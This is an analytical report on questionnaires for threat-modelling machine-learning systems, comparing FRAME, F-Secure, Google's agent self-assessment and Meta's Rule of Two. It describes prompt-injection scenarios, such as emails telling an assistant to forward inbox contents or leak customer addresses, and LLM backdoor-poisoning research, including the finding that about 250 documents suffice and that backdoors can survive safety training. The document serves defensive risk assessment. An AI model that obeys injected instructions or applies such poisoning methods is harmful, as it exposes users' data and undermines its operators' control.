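The context of use helps to decide which threat actors should have a form. Breier and colleagues list motives such as financial gain, industrial espionage, sabotage, revenge and fame. At the shop, a seller might pay for false reviews, a competing platform might want a copy of the model, and an employee with a grievance might want the ranking to fail in public.

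Suppose the shop has completed the form for a fake buyer and now starts again for an employee who can open the training database. Many of the answers about harm stay the same, because a misled buyer loses the same amount whoever wrote the false review. The rating for Q7 may rise, since an employee could sell a copy of the model to a competitor, which costs the shop more than a fake buyer using a copy to test reviews. The rating for Q3 may also rise, because an employee who knows what the team monitors could keep one group of reviews at the bottom for months.

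Q4 and Q6 no longer fit well. The employee can look up which reviews are in the training data and copy them, without needing a sophisticated attack on the model. The reviews are just as sensitive as before, so FRAME's ratings for these questions should not fall. But the likely threat is now ordinary theft, which a catalogue of attacks on machine learning doesn't cover.

FRAME's wording leaves some doubt about whether respondents should reconsider harm at all. All the questions about harm refer to "an attacker", except Q2, which doesn't mention anyone. By contrast, ten of the 18 questions about the conditions for an attack refer to a threat actor's access, knowledge or abilities, and these clearly need new answers. Answers about facts such as how often the team retrains the model stay the same. The question about the feedback that the model gives its users could easily mislead the shop, because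 buyers see only a review's position, while an employee may see the actual score. A respondent who copies the old answer would rule out attacks that need scores, even though the employee could carry them out.

The benefit for insiders is largely untested, because the threat actor in at least five of FRAME's six trials was an outsider, such as a seller, a sender of emails or a group of infected devices on a network. Separate forms can also miss cooperation between threat actors. A seller who bribes an employee combines the seller's motive with the employee's access, so the shop should treat the pair as an additional threat actor.

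### When the use changes

Suppose a company sells the same image classifier for sorting holiday photos and for checking passports at a border. If the photo software mistakes a beach for a desert, the owner moves the picture. At the border, a wrong output could admit someone with a false document, and Shapira and colleagues use a manipulated passport image as an example of the harm in Q1. The Q1 rating would therefore be very low for the photo software and very high for the border system. The ratings for Q2 and Q8 would also be higher at the border, because a hidden trigger could let through anyone who knew it and a slow system would cause long queues. The answers about who gains and whether an officer checks the result would change too.

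FRAME's questions about the model would not reveal the difference between the two uses. The type of model, task and data are identical, and the respondent could reasonably choose "computer vision" as the domain for both. So the company needs a separate form for each use, even though it has only one model. It also has to reconsider the album's answer to Q7, because a copy of the album software's model would allow an attacker to practise on the same model that is used at the border. The company should complete a new form before each new use and then review the existing ones.

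A chatbot's use can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the shop launches one to answer questions about delivery, but customers start asking it which products are safe for people with allergies, and some rely on its answers. The model and the ways of accessing it are the same, but a wrong answer could now injure someone, so Q1 and F-Secure's questions on critical areas and declining quality need new answers. If the shop later lets the chatbot issue refunds, a customer could manipulate it to take money, and the answer to Google's question about agents changes from no to yes.

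The shop decided to allow refunds, and it can require a new form whenever it approves a new tool, data source or group of users. Nobody at the shop approved the allergy questions, so to catch changes like this, someone has to regularly read a sample of conversations and compare them with the use described in the form. Breier and colleagues recommend applying risk management continuously throughout a model's life, but a fixed review date is easier to enforce. A yes/no question can also miss a change. If the chatbot first issued refunds only on instructions from staff and later did so for customers, the answer to Google's question would be yes both times, even though the threat actors are very different.

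Questions about the context of use are hardest to answer for general-purpose models, because their makers can't know all the ways they will be used. Marchal and colleagues note that many practitioners take a model that someone else trained and adapt it to a different task. The maker can answer FRAME's questions about leaked training data and stolen models, and can estimate what a slowdown of its own service would cost. But it can't say how severe a wrong output would be, because that depends on whether a customer uses the model to write advertisements or to summarise medical records.

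The maker can complete a form for each broad class of use it permits, and give customers the facts they can't find out themselves, such as where the training data came from. Each customer then answers the questions about decisions, harm and human checks for its own system. Customers would need to answer them again when they put the model to a new use, and the maker would need to complete another form when it permits a new class of use or discovers one it had not foreseen. This approach is better than assuming the worst and rating every wrong output "very high", which is safe in a sense but doesn't help in deciding which uses need the most protection.

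Even with this division, FRAME misses some malicious uses. Its integrity questions concern incorrect outputs, but a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write convincing fraudulent emails gets the output they wanted, and the victims are people who never used the model. F-Secure's Q12 does prompt the respondent to consider malicious uses, but a maker of general-purpose models would need to ask about them in far more detail.

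## Questions about the attack surface

An attacker needs a way to reach the system as well as a motive. The attack surface consists of points of influence, where the attacker can change something, such as a label or an input, and points of observation, where they can learn something, such as a score or the model's response time. Many attacks need both. The shop's fake buyer, for example, influences the system by posting a review and observes it by checking where the review appears.

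*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) describes access with a function, AC: A × E → R. It takes an asset from A (such as a file or a model) and an entity from E (a person, a group or a program), and returns a level of privilege from R, such as none, read or write. In one example, the function returns "write" for a training data file and a user called John, so John can modify or delete the file. In the terms used here, read access is a point of observation and write access is a point of influence.

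A table of permissions would miss the main route into the shop's training data. It would list a buyer's access to the training file as "none", but the buyer's reviews can still enter the file when the shop retrains its model. A questionnaire therefore has to ask where the data come from as well as who can open them.

### From data collection to use

Tidjon and Khomh studied 89 attack scenarios from incident databases and the research literature, and found that attackers most often targeted data collection, training, testing and inference. These stages span most of a model's life, so a questionnaire must cover more than one, though it can leave out any that don't apply. *ADMIn*, by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, presents AI software development as a series of processes and lets the analyst remove irrelevant ones. A company that buys a finished model could remove most of the early processes, although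 it would still inherit any problems introduced at the supplier.

The table below sorts the access questions by stage. The F-Secure questions come from *Attack surface and vulnerabilities of the ML system*.

| Stage | F-Secure | FRAME | Attacks that the answers open or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Q1–3, Q7, Q8 | Q12, Q25, Q26 | Poisoning, backdoors, attacks rehearsed on similar data |
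| Labelling | Q5, Q6 | Q13 | Poisoning through false labels |
| Training | Q13–15, Q17 | Q17, Q19, Q28 | Backdoors in a supplied model, changes to the model itself |
| Deployment | Q18 | Q27 | Theft of the model, white-box attacks |
| Use | Q19, Q20, Q22–24 | Q22–24, Q29 | Evasion, extraction, membership inference, resource exhaustion |

F-Secure's Q1 is about the sources of the training data, since outsiders can poison any source they can write to. Q2 is about provenance, meaning whether the organisation authenticates its sources and records which data each one supplied. Good records let the shop find and remove all the reviews from a seller who posted false ones, but they don't stop the seller from posting them. Q7 is about where the organisation stores the data. An employee or intruder with access to the stored data can alter or delete existing reviews, whereas a buyer can only add new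 ones. Kumar and colleagues consider alteration and deletion harder than addition, because the attacker needs knowledge of the data and access to them, but note that flaws in the surrounding software can provide both.

Q8 and Q17 on F-Secure's form concern serialization libraries, which turn data or a trained model into a file and back again. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code hidden in a file when someone loads it, so an attacker who supplies the file can take over the computer without having to cause errors in the model's output. Tidjon and Khomh list pickle among the software dependencies behind the most severe vulnerabilities in the machine learning projects they examined.

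An attacker can influence labels separately from the rest of the data. If the shop treats "helpful" votes as labels, a seller can mislead the model by voting, without writing a review. F-Secure's Q5 and Q6 cover how the team labels its data and whether outsiders can change the labels, while FRAME's Q13 covers how easily the threat actor could corrupt them. If the team is certain that outsiders can't change the labels, it can rule out poisoning through false labels but not clean-label poisoning, which in the mapping by Shapira and colleagues requires influence over the data but not the labels.

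FRAME's Q12 and Q13 also need a "not possible" option, because their scales only run from "very easy" to "very hard". A company that trained its model once, on its own sensor readings, and never retrained it can't answer that a customer has no way to poison the data. FRAME does offer "not possible" in Q22 and Q23, which are about manipulating inputs.

In FRAME, Q25 covers how easily an attacker could identify the exact training data, and Q26 covers how easily they could find or build a similar dataset. An attacker with either dataset can train their own model and practise attacks on it. The shop therefore gains little by keeping its list of training reviews secret, because anyone can copy similar reviews from its public pages.

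During training, the danger often comes from suppliers. F-Secure's Q13 asks whether the team started from a pre-trained model, which might contain a backdoor before the team adds any data. Q14 asks about outside training platforms, whose staff may be able to see the data or alter the model. Q15 asks about outside software libraries, but almost everyone will answer yes. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that 88.8% used open-source code to develop their models. A question with the same answer for nearly every system can't help tailor a threat model. Asking who checks new versions of each library would distinguish systems better.

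FRAME's Q17 asks how secure the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) are against "unauthorized changes". An attacker who can change them can corrupt the model without poisoning any data. The wording covers outsiders but misses an employee whose job includes updating the model, because even that employee's malicious changes are authorised. Q19 and Q28 cover what the attacker can observe during training, such as scores, computing time or energy use. These observations help a poisoner tell whether their data are having an effect. The shop's buyer probably sees none of them, but can check the public ranking after each retraining.

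The answer to F-Secure's Q18, on deployment, can settle whether white-box attacks are realistic. Outsiders see only the results of a model that runs on the shop's own server, but if the model runs inside a phone app, a determined user may be able to extract the file and study it. FRAME's Q27 covers the same issue in terms of the attacker's knowledge, with answers that range from "complete knowledge" to "unknown".

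Q20 and Q22 on F-Secure's form ask whether the organisation protects the authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of inputs and predictions. This protection stops someone from altering a review before it reaches the model, or a score before it reaches the page. It doesn't stop evasion, because a fake buyer's review reaches the model unaltered.

FRAME separates digital from physical influence. Q22 covers digital manipulation of the inputs, and the shop's version asks how easily someone can submit a review. Q23 covers physical manipulation, such as placing an object in front of a camera. The shop's version suggests the answer "not possible", which is sensible for text but would be a serious mistake for a passport gate. Q29 asks whether the attacker can measure the running system, for example by timing it. An attacker who can do this could use the delays to guide a resource exhaustion attack.

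Some attacks require the attacker to influence the system at two stages. To plant and use a backdoor, the attacker must first get poisoned examples into the training data and later submit an input that contains the trigger. In the shop, an attacker could do both through a single review form. Blocking either step defeats the attack, but a respondent who answers one question at a time may not notice that both are possible.

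### How much the output reveals

F-Secure's Q24 is about the granularity of the model's predictions, and FRAME's Q24 has four answers: full access, scores, decisions or no feedback. The difference matters, for example, when the fake buyer wants to push a review up the page.

With full access to the model, the buyer can calculate, before posting anything, which change of wording would raise the score most. With only scores, they have to experiment, but they learn from each attempt: if a new adjective moves the score from 0.61 to 0.64, they keep it and try another. With only decisions, such as "shown" or "hidden", the same adjective may appear to do nothing because the score hasn't crossed the threshold. The buyer then needs more attempts, which gives the shop more chances to notice them.

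With no feedback, the buyer can still train a substitute model on public reviews, find wording that fools the substitute, and hope it also fools the original. Researchers call this transfer. In FRAME's mapping, every version of model extraction and membership inference depends on feedback, but transfer-based evasion doesn't, so hiding the output blocks the first two attacks but not this form of evasion. If the respondent chooses "decisions", FRAME rules out white-box and score-based attacks because, as Shapira and colleagues explain, both rely on more detailed feedback.

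The shop does not fit this scale neatly. FRAME's customised question treats a review's position in the list as decision-based feedback, but a position among 200 reviews can carry up to log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, while a yes/no decision carries at most one. The buyer can also post two versions of a review and see which ranks higher, which comes close to comparing their scores. A respondent who follows FRAME's guidance would therefore rule out score-based attacks, although a patient buyer might manage something similar. It would be safer to ask exactly what a user sees and let the tool classify the feedback.

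F-Secure's Q23 is a useful supplement because it asks whether users receive anything besides the prediction. A label such as "ranked highly because it mentions product details" may help honest reviewers write better reviews, but it also shows dishonest ones what to imitate.

### What access real systems allow

The survey of 271 practitioners tested how closely the access assumed in research matches the access that real systems allow. Its anonymous form had 43 questions about the respondents, one AI project of their choice, and AI security. Respondents filled it in between April and July 2023, and 201 answered every question. Respondents classed the training data, the test data, the model and its outputs each as "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". The researchers then checked whether each system met the conditions for the most studied attacks.

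| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Share of systems that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through training data | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs but not the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
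| Inference of general traits of the data | Model parameters | 4.8% |

These figures count only access that practitioners know about, and the researchers warn that real exposure may be higher. The researchers also counted both clients and employees as part of the company. Under that definition, the shop's buyers could be insiders or outsiders, so the figures may understate what customers can do.

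The low figure for poisoning is the most misleading, because training data that outsiders can't access may still come from public sources. Among respondents who said their training data was not accessible, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources such as the internet, and another 7.4% took between half and three-quarters. An attacker could poison this data by editing a web page that the company will copy, without entering the company's storage. A questionnaire that asked only whether outsiders can access the training data would have recorded all these systems as safe from poisoning.

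Attackers also need enough queries. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares respondents' query limits with an overview of 11 black-box evasion papers, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range, which the paper presents as a mismatch. But an attacker who needs 1,000 queries can also attack a system that allows more, and about 24% of systems do, including 15.6% that have no limit. The paper also reports that 36.5% of systems allow no queries, but the lowest answer in the printed question is "<10", so some of these systems may allow a few.

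The survey also provides unplanned evidence for preferring factual questions. Several questions used a scale from 0 to 100, including how likely respondents were to notice an attack, how secret their input features were and how easily they could assess the quality of their data. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers dropped these questions because the answers contained too little information. The questions about access worked much better. Unfortunately, the researchers also dropped a planned question about whether systems hide their confidence scores, because early testers found it too specific for the range of systems in the survey.

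Finally, the researchers examined whether a respondent's background influenced the access their system allowed. They tested seven factors, including years of work in AI security, against eight properties of the system, such as access to the training data and the number of queries. With 56 tests, some would look significant by chance, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/56, or about 0.0009. AI security knowledge had no significant relationship with any of these properties. People with more AI knowledge, and those whose projects were further along, used less public data, but the correlations were weak to moderate (between −0.23 and −0.34).

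This result doesn't show that people without security experience describe their systems accurately, because nobody compared the answers with the systems. It also doesn't rule out a small influence, since no correlation weaker than −0.23 passed the strict threshold. The researchers suggest that the application, the industry or the business model may determine access instead. That seems plausible. A shop would publish its ranking whether or not it hired a security expert, because buyers want to see it. A questionnaire should therefore ask every respondent about access rather than assume that an experienced team has a small attack surface.

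### Agents that read and act

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as an email account or a database, to carry out tasks. This changes the attack surface, because anything the agent reads can influence it through prompt injection, and an attacker whose injection succeeds can do whatever the agent can do.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions, each about a control:

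- Does the agent have its own identity, with access only to the data and tools it needs?
- Does it keep a record of its actions, inputs and outputs?
- Can people oversee actions that involve critical systems or sensitive data?
- Does the underlying model have built-in safeguards against prompt injection?
- Do policies limit what the agent's tools can do?
- Does the agent check incoming requests for attacks and its responses for leaks?
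- Has anyone tested it with prompt injection attacks?

The result lists two risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and sorts the seven controls into those in place and those that "need consideration". The advice is mostly sound. For instance, the first control limits the damage even when an injection succeeds. But the answers don't show what the agent reads, so an agent that reads only the staff handbook would get the same two risks as one that reads strangers' email, even though Google's definition of rogue actions mentions "untrusted content".

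The first question also needs a follow-up about authorisation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. For example, a customer's message could trick the shop's chatbot into paying a refund it shouldn't, even though its login is valid.

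Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) comes closer to describing the attack surface. It works as a test with three questions:

- Can the agent process untrustworthy inputs?
- Can it access sensitive systems or private data?
- Can it change state or communicate externally?

"Changing state" means altering something, for example by deleting a file or placing an order. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session. If it needs all three, it should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025), Simon Willison had already warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, and Meta credits him as an inspiration.

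Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions for the assistant to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders or run in a test environment without real data, or a person could check each message before it goes out.

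The rule is useful because a non-expert can apply it in minutes and it doesn't depend on the model's ability to recognise an attack. The security blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025) welcomed Meta's plain statement that prompt injection is unsolved, and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed it could be fixed.

Critics of the Rule of Two object mainly to what it permits. The original diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labelled every combination of two properties "Safe". Willison rightly replied in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. For example, a shop's AI assistant needs no private data to hide abusive reviews, but a malicious review could instruct it to hide favourable reviews of a rival's product. Willison also noted that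 an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta itself cautions that the rule targets only the most severe consequences of prompt injection and doesn't replace other defences.

All three questions also contain a word that the respondent has to interpret. One owner may regard a refund system as sensitive and another may not. It is unclear whether an agent changes state when it writes a note in its own memory. If such a write does not count, the questionnaire could miss an attack in which an attacker plants an instruction in one session and it takes effect in a later one, when the agent has access to private data.

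### "Only employees use it"

Suppose the shop gives its support staff an assistant that summarises messages in a shared inbox, looks up orders and sends replies. The owner correctly states that only employees use it. But anyone can write to the inbox, so a stranger can email an instruction to include other customers' addresses in the reply. A questionnaire could miss this risk if it only covers who uses the assistant and not who can write the text it reads.

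| Question | The owner's likely answer | Does it reveal the stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the assistant? | Employees | No, because the stranger never uses it |
| How easily can the threat actor manipulate its inputs digitally? (FRAME, Q22) | Not possible, since strangers have no login | Only if the owner counts emails as inputs |
| Who or what produces its inputs? (F-Secure, Q19) | Employees, who type the requests | Perhaps, if "what" reminds the owner of the inbox |
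| Does it check incoming requests for attacks? (Google) | Yes or no | No, because neither answer identifies who wrote the content |
| Can it process untrustworthy inputs? (Meta) | No, because the staff are trustworthy | Only if the owner knows that email counts |
| Who can write any of the text that it reads, including emails, attachments, web pages and database records? | Anyone with the address | Yes |

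The last wording works because it is about authors, whereas words such as "use" and "input" make people think of someone typing into a box. The owner can answer it without knowing what prompt injection is or deciding whether an email is trustworthy, and whoever manages the inbox can check whether it accepts outside messages.

The questionnaire should split the topic of what the assistant reads into two questions. The first is what the assistant can read. The full list should preferably come from the settings that connect it to other software, since people forget sources. The second is who could have written the content in each source. The answer has to include the original author as well as the immediate sender, because an employee may forward a stranger's message, and a filter for trusted senders would let it through. Order records need the same care if customers can type delivery notes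 into them.

For this assistant, the answers to all three of Meta's questions are then yes, so a person should approve its replies. But approval may not be enough, since Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and an employee with hundreds of drafts could easily miss an extra address. The shop could also restrict each lookup to the orders of the customer who sent the message, so that the assistant has no other customer's address to reveal.

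## Questions about the model and its data

Model and dataset characteristics are properties that make an attack easier or harder for someone who already has the access it requires. For example, two hospitals might both let outsiders query a diagnostic model and see its scores. If one model has memorised many patients' records and the other has learned only general patterns, membership inference will work much better against the first, although the attack surface is the same.

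A data scientist can look up most of these characteristics. But an answer helps rank threats only if it distinguishes more vulnerable systems from less vulnerable ones, and the evidence that it does is much stronger for some characteristics than for others. The table lists the relevant questions in F-Secure's *Attack surface and vulnerabilities of the ML system* and in FRAME, and why each might matter.

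| Characteristic | F-Secure | FRAME | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Q4 | None | Each record may have less influence in a larger dataset |
| Type of data | Q9 | Q32 | Attackers manipulate text, images and sound differently |
| Representation and features | Q10 | Q14 | The attacker has to change something the model measures |
| Task | Q11 | Q31 | Some attacks apply only to some tasks |
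| Type of model | Q12 | Q30 | Some attacks exploit one kind of model |
| Domain | None | Q33 | Attacks on similar systems may be a guide |
| Validation of data | None | Q15, Q16 | Filters may remove malicious examples |
| Retraining | Q16 | Q18, Q20 | Each round gives new data some influence |
| Online evaluation | None | Q21 | The team may notice that a model has got worse |

### Type of data, task and model

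FRAME uses the answers to Q30–Q33 to find published attacks on similar systems. The answers determine which evidence counts, but they don't measure vulnerability. If researchers have rarely attacked decision trees in finance, FRAME will find few close matches for a bank that uses one, but that doesn't make the bank's system any safer.

There is some evidence that the type of model matters in itself. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) summarises earlier experiments in which both the model type and the complexity of the classification problem affected membership inference. But FRAME's four options for Q30 are too coarse to capture much of the effect of model type. "Standard ML", for instance, covers both support vector machines, which learn from labelled examples, and k-means, which groups unlabelled ones.

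Some of the other options overlap. Q31 lists "LLM" alongside classification and regression, although a large language model can do either. If the shop used one to score reviews, its data scientist could reasonably choose "LLM" or "regression", and FRAME might retrieve different attacks depending on the answer. Q33 has no option for retail, so the shop would probably choose text, which it has already chosen for Q32. F-Secure lets respondents select several answers about data, representation, task and model, which would suit a shop that scores customers' photos as well as their words.

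Asking about the type of data is most useful for ruling attacks out. Shapira and colleagues found no physical attacks on text systems in the research they collected, but 14.5% of the attacks on speech systems were physical, such as playing a distorted command near a microphone.

### What makes membership inference easier

Since at least 2016, researchers have studied which models leak whether a given record was in their training data. Much of the work concerns overfitting, which occurs when a model performs much better on its training data than on new data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, names overfitting as the main reason membership inference attacks work.

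A very simple attack can use the gap between a model's training and test accuracy to guess whether a record was in the training data. The attacker takes a record whose correct label they know, and guesses that it was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. Suppose the model is right about 99% of its training records and 80% of new ones, and the attacker tests equal numbers of each. They guess correctly for 99% of the training records and 20% of the new ones, or 59.5% overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In general, the success rate is (1 + g)/2, where g is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy.

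A large gap therefore guarantees some leakage, but leakage can still occur when the gap is small, because better attacks also use the model's confidence or its internal parameters. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that more overfitted models were more vulnerable but argues, against earlier work, that the correlation is not strong. People using a questionnaire can treat a large gap as a warning, but they shouldn't rule out the attack just because the gap is small.

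The number of classes, or possible answers, also affects how much a model leaks about its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) reports that when models sorted the same data on shoppers' purchases into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes, those with fewer classes leaked less. The paper's explanation is that a model with many classes has to extract more distinctive features from the data, and so retains more information about it. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) compared seven datasets and linked vulnerability to both the number of classes and how much the records within a class differ, although the differences within a class were not always the dominant factor.

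Membership information leakage generally decreases as the training set grows. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) proves this for a simplified model of training. *Stolen Memories* (2019) found a similar but noisier trend across real datasets, though two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, were notable exceptions.

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, combined dataset size and number of classes into one measure, the number of examples per class (S). In fine-tuned networks, the attacker's advantage fell as a power law, roughly c × S^(−β), where c and β are constants. If β were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many examples per class would reduce the advantage to a tenth.

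F-Secure's Q4 asks about the amount of training data, but the answer is hard to interpret without the number of classes. A hospital with 100,000 records has an average of 50,000 per class if its model answers only "ill" or "healthy", but 100 per class if it chooses among 1,000 diagnoses. F-Secure doesn't ask for the number of classes, and FRAME doesn't ask for that or the amount of data.

The average can also hide the people most at risk. Tobaben and colleagues found a similar power law for the most vulnerable records, but protecting those records adequately would take a very large dataset. A patient with a rare disease may stand out no matter how many patients with common conditions the hospital adds. The hospital should therefore report the size of its smallest class as well as the average.

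Neither questionnaire covers overfitting. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the survey of 271 practitioners, also left it out as too complex. The causes of overfitting are complex, but most teams already record accuracy on training and test data, so a questionnaire could ask for both figures and calculate the gap.

### Features and the size of the input

F-Secure's Q10 asks how the team represents data when it enters the model, and FRAME's Q14 asks whether the team designs features by hand. The shop might calculate the length, sentiment and readability of each review, or give the model the full text. Handmade features can hinder an attacker who doesn't know what they are. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* gives the example of malware detection, where developers keep the encoding of files secret. But sellers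 who work out that the shop's model rewards length can exploit it just by writing longer reviews.

The answer to Q14 is therefore ambiguous, but it should have little effect on FRAME's ranking because FRAME's mapping marks feature engineering as relevant to every attack. FRAME multiplies the factors for each attack, takes logarithms and rescales the results between the lowest and the highest, so a factor common to all attacks almost cancels out.

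The number of features may matter for evasion, because an attacker can make many small changes that add up. Suppose a linear model sums n independent features, each with standard deviation σ, using weights of equal size. The score's standard deviation is then proportional to σ√n. An attacker who shifts every feature by a small amount ε in the direction that helps them moves the score by an amount proportional to εn, or (ε/σ)√n standard deviations. If ε is 1% of σ, the attacker moves the score by a tenth of a standard deviation with 100 features, and by one standard deviation with 10,000.

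This calculation suits images better than reviews, because an attacker can adjust each pixel slightly, while replacing a word is rarely a small change and readers may notice it. Real models are also not linear, and their features are not independent.

Neither F-Secure nor FRAME asks how many features a model has. In the survey of 271 practitioners, over half reported between 10 and 1,000 features per input, and the researchers note that small inputs combined with large datasets have received little study. A questionnaire could easily ask for the number, but its designers would have little basis for turning it into a score.

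### Dataset size and poisoning

A large dataset does not necessarily protect against poisoning. It would if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, because the number of malicious examples needed would grow with the dataset until the attack became impractical. Much of the research described attacks in percentages, which encouraged this assumption. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* cites an overview of 16 poisoning papers, all of which altered at least 10% of the training data.

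In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of malicious documents or on their share of the training data. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

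The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. The experiment's standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Dividing 420,000 by these totals gives the shares in the table. The last row shows, for comparison, how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the data, a share assumed in earlier work on language models.

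| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

Assuming a fixed share of 0.1% in a questionnaire would overestimate the attacker's work on the largest model by a factor of about 600.

Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of data, and again the number of malicious documents mattered more than their share of the data. The pattern held when they continued training an existing model, Pythia, to add a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data for Llama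 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

One explanation in the paper is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the result also held for models of the same size. The trigger also appears nowhere in the clean data, which probably helps the attacker because more clean documents don't contradict what the model learns from the malicious ones.

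If that is right, the result may not extend to poisoning without a trigger. Suppose a seller wants the shop's model to favour every review that praises one brand. A larger number of genuine reviews of that brand could dilute the seller's false ones. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their results don't cover this case.

The study also tested no models with more than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers note that more complex behaviour, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in certain situations, might require more examples. They placed the malicious documents in the training data themselves, so the experiments don't show how hard it is to get them there. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of DOLMA, a dataset for training language models. That is far more than 0.00016%, but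 getting that many edits accepted and into a training set is a separate problem from making the backdoor work.

A high answer to F-Secure's Q4 therefore shouldn't lower the score for backdoors, though it can reasonably lower the score for membership inference if there are many examples per class. A more useful question about backdoors is how many examples one outsider could contribute. The shop could look up how many reviews an account can post between training rounds, and how many accounts a person can open with the same payment card. It should record the result as a count rather than a percentage, since a seller with 250 accepted reviews might be a serious threat even if those reviews are a tiny fraction of the total.

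### Validation, retraining and evaluation

FRAME's Q15 asks how thoroughly the team validates training data, for example by removing anomalies, and Q16 asks the same about inputs to the finished model. Q16's options, "none", "basic" and "extensive", describe how much checking is done but not what it can detect. A filter for improbable text might well catch the gibberish in the main poisoning experiment, but it would be less likely to catch a fluent German translation.

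Souly and colleagues also point out that anomaly filters can raise false alarms, because real data contain many anomalies. They cite 2025 research in which attackers taught a model particular responses that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those responses would find nothing. A respondent's claim of "extensive" validation is therefore weak evidence against poisoning unless they can say which malicious examples the filters have caught in a test.

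F-Secure's Q16 and FRAME's Q18 are both about how often a model is retrained. Frequent retraining gives newly poisoned data more chances to take effect, but further training on clean data can weaken an existing backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the malicious examples into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

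The answer "often" doesn't show which effect is more likely, so it would help to ask how long data stay in the training set. If the shop retrains its model from scratch on every review it has ever received, a malicious review from three years ago is included in each round of training. If it uses only the past six months' reviews, the attacker has to keep posting malicious reviews.

FRAME's Q21 asks about online evaluation, including A/B testing, in which a company gives different users different versions of a model and compares the results. In the mapping by Shapira and colleagues, the answer affects ordinary poisoning but not backdoors. This makes sense because if poisoning made the shop's ranking worse for everyone, the new version would probably lose the comparison. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, so a backdoored version could still win.

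### Models from a supplier

Of the 271 practitioners surveyed in 2023, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. FRAME's Q20 asks whether the team fine-tunes its model or retrains it from scratch, but not who made the original model. A team that updates its own model each month would therefore give the same answer as one that adapts a third-party model. F-Secure's question about pre-trained models is a better way to identify teams that adapt third-party models.

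It is unclear how often fine-tuning removes a hidden weakness. Souly and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. In another 2024 study, by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that produced gibberish survived, but most of those that made the model accept harmful requests did not. Souly and colleagues' own pretraining attacks did not survive further training, but they tested this only on small models with supervised fine-tuning, and they say they have not assessed realistic safety training.

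A questionnaire shouldn't rest on the assumption that fine-tuning makes a supplied model safe. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it too and practise evasion on something close to the finished system.

Buyers of a model can answer questions about their own fine-tuning data, but probably not about the original training. They may not know how much data the supplier used, whether anyone checked it, or how accurate the model was on it. Some suppliers publish a model card, which describes the model's intended uses, training and test results. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset and describes, for example, who collected the data, how they collected it, and what they removed.

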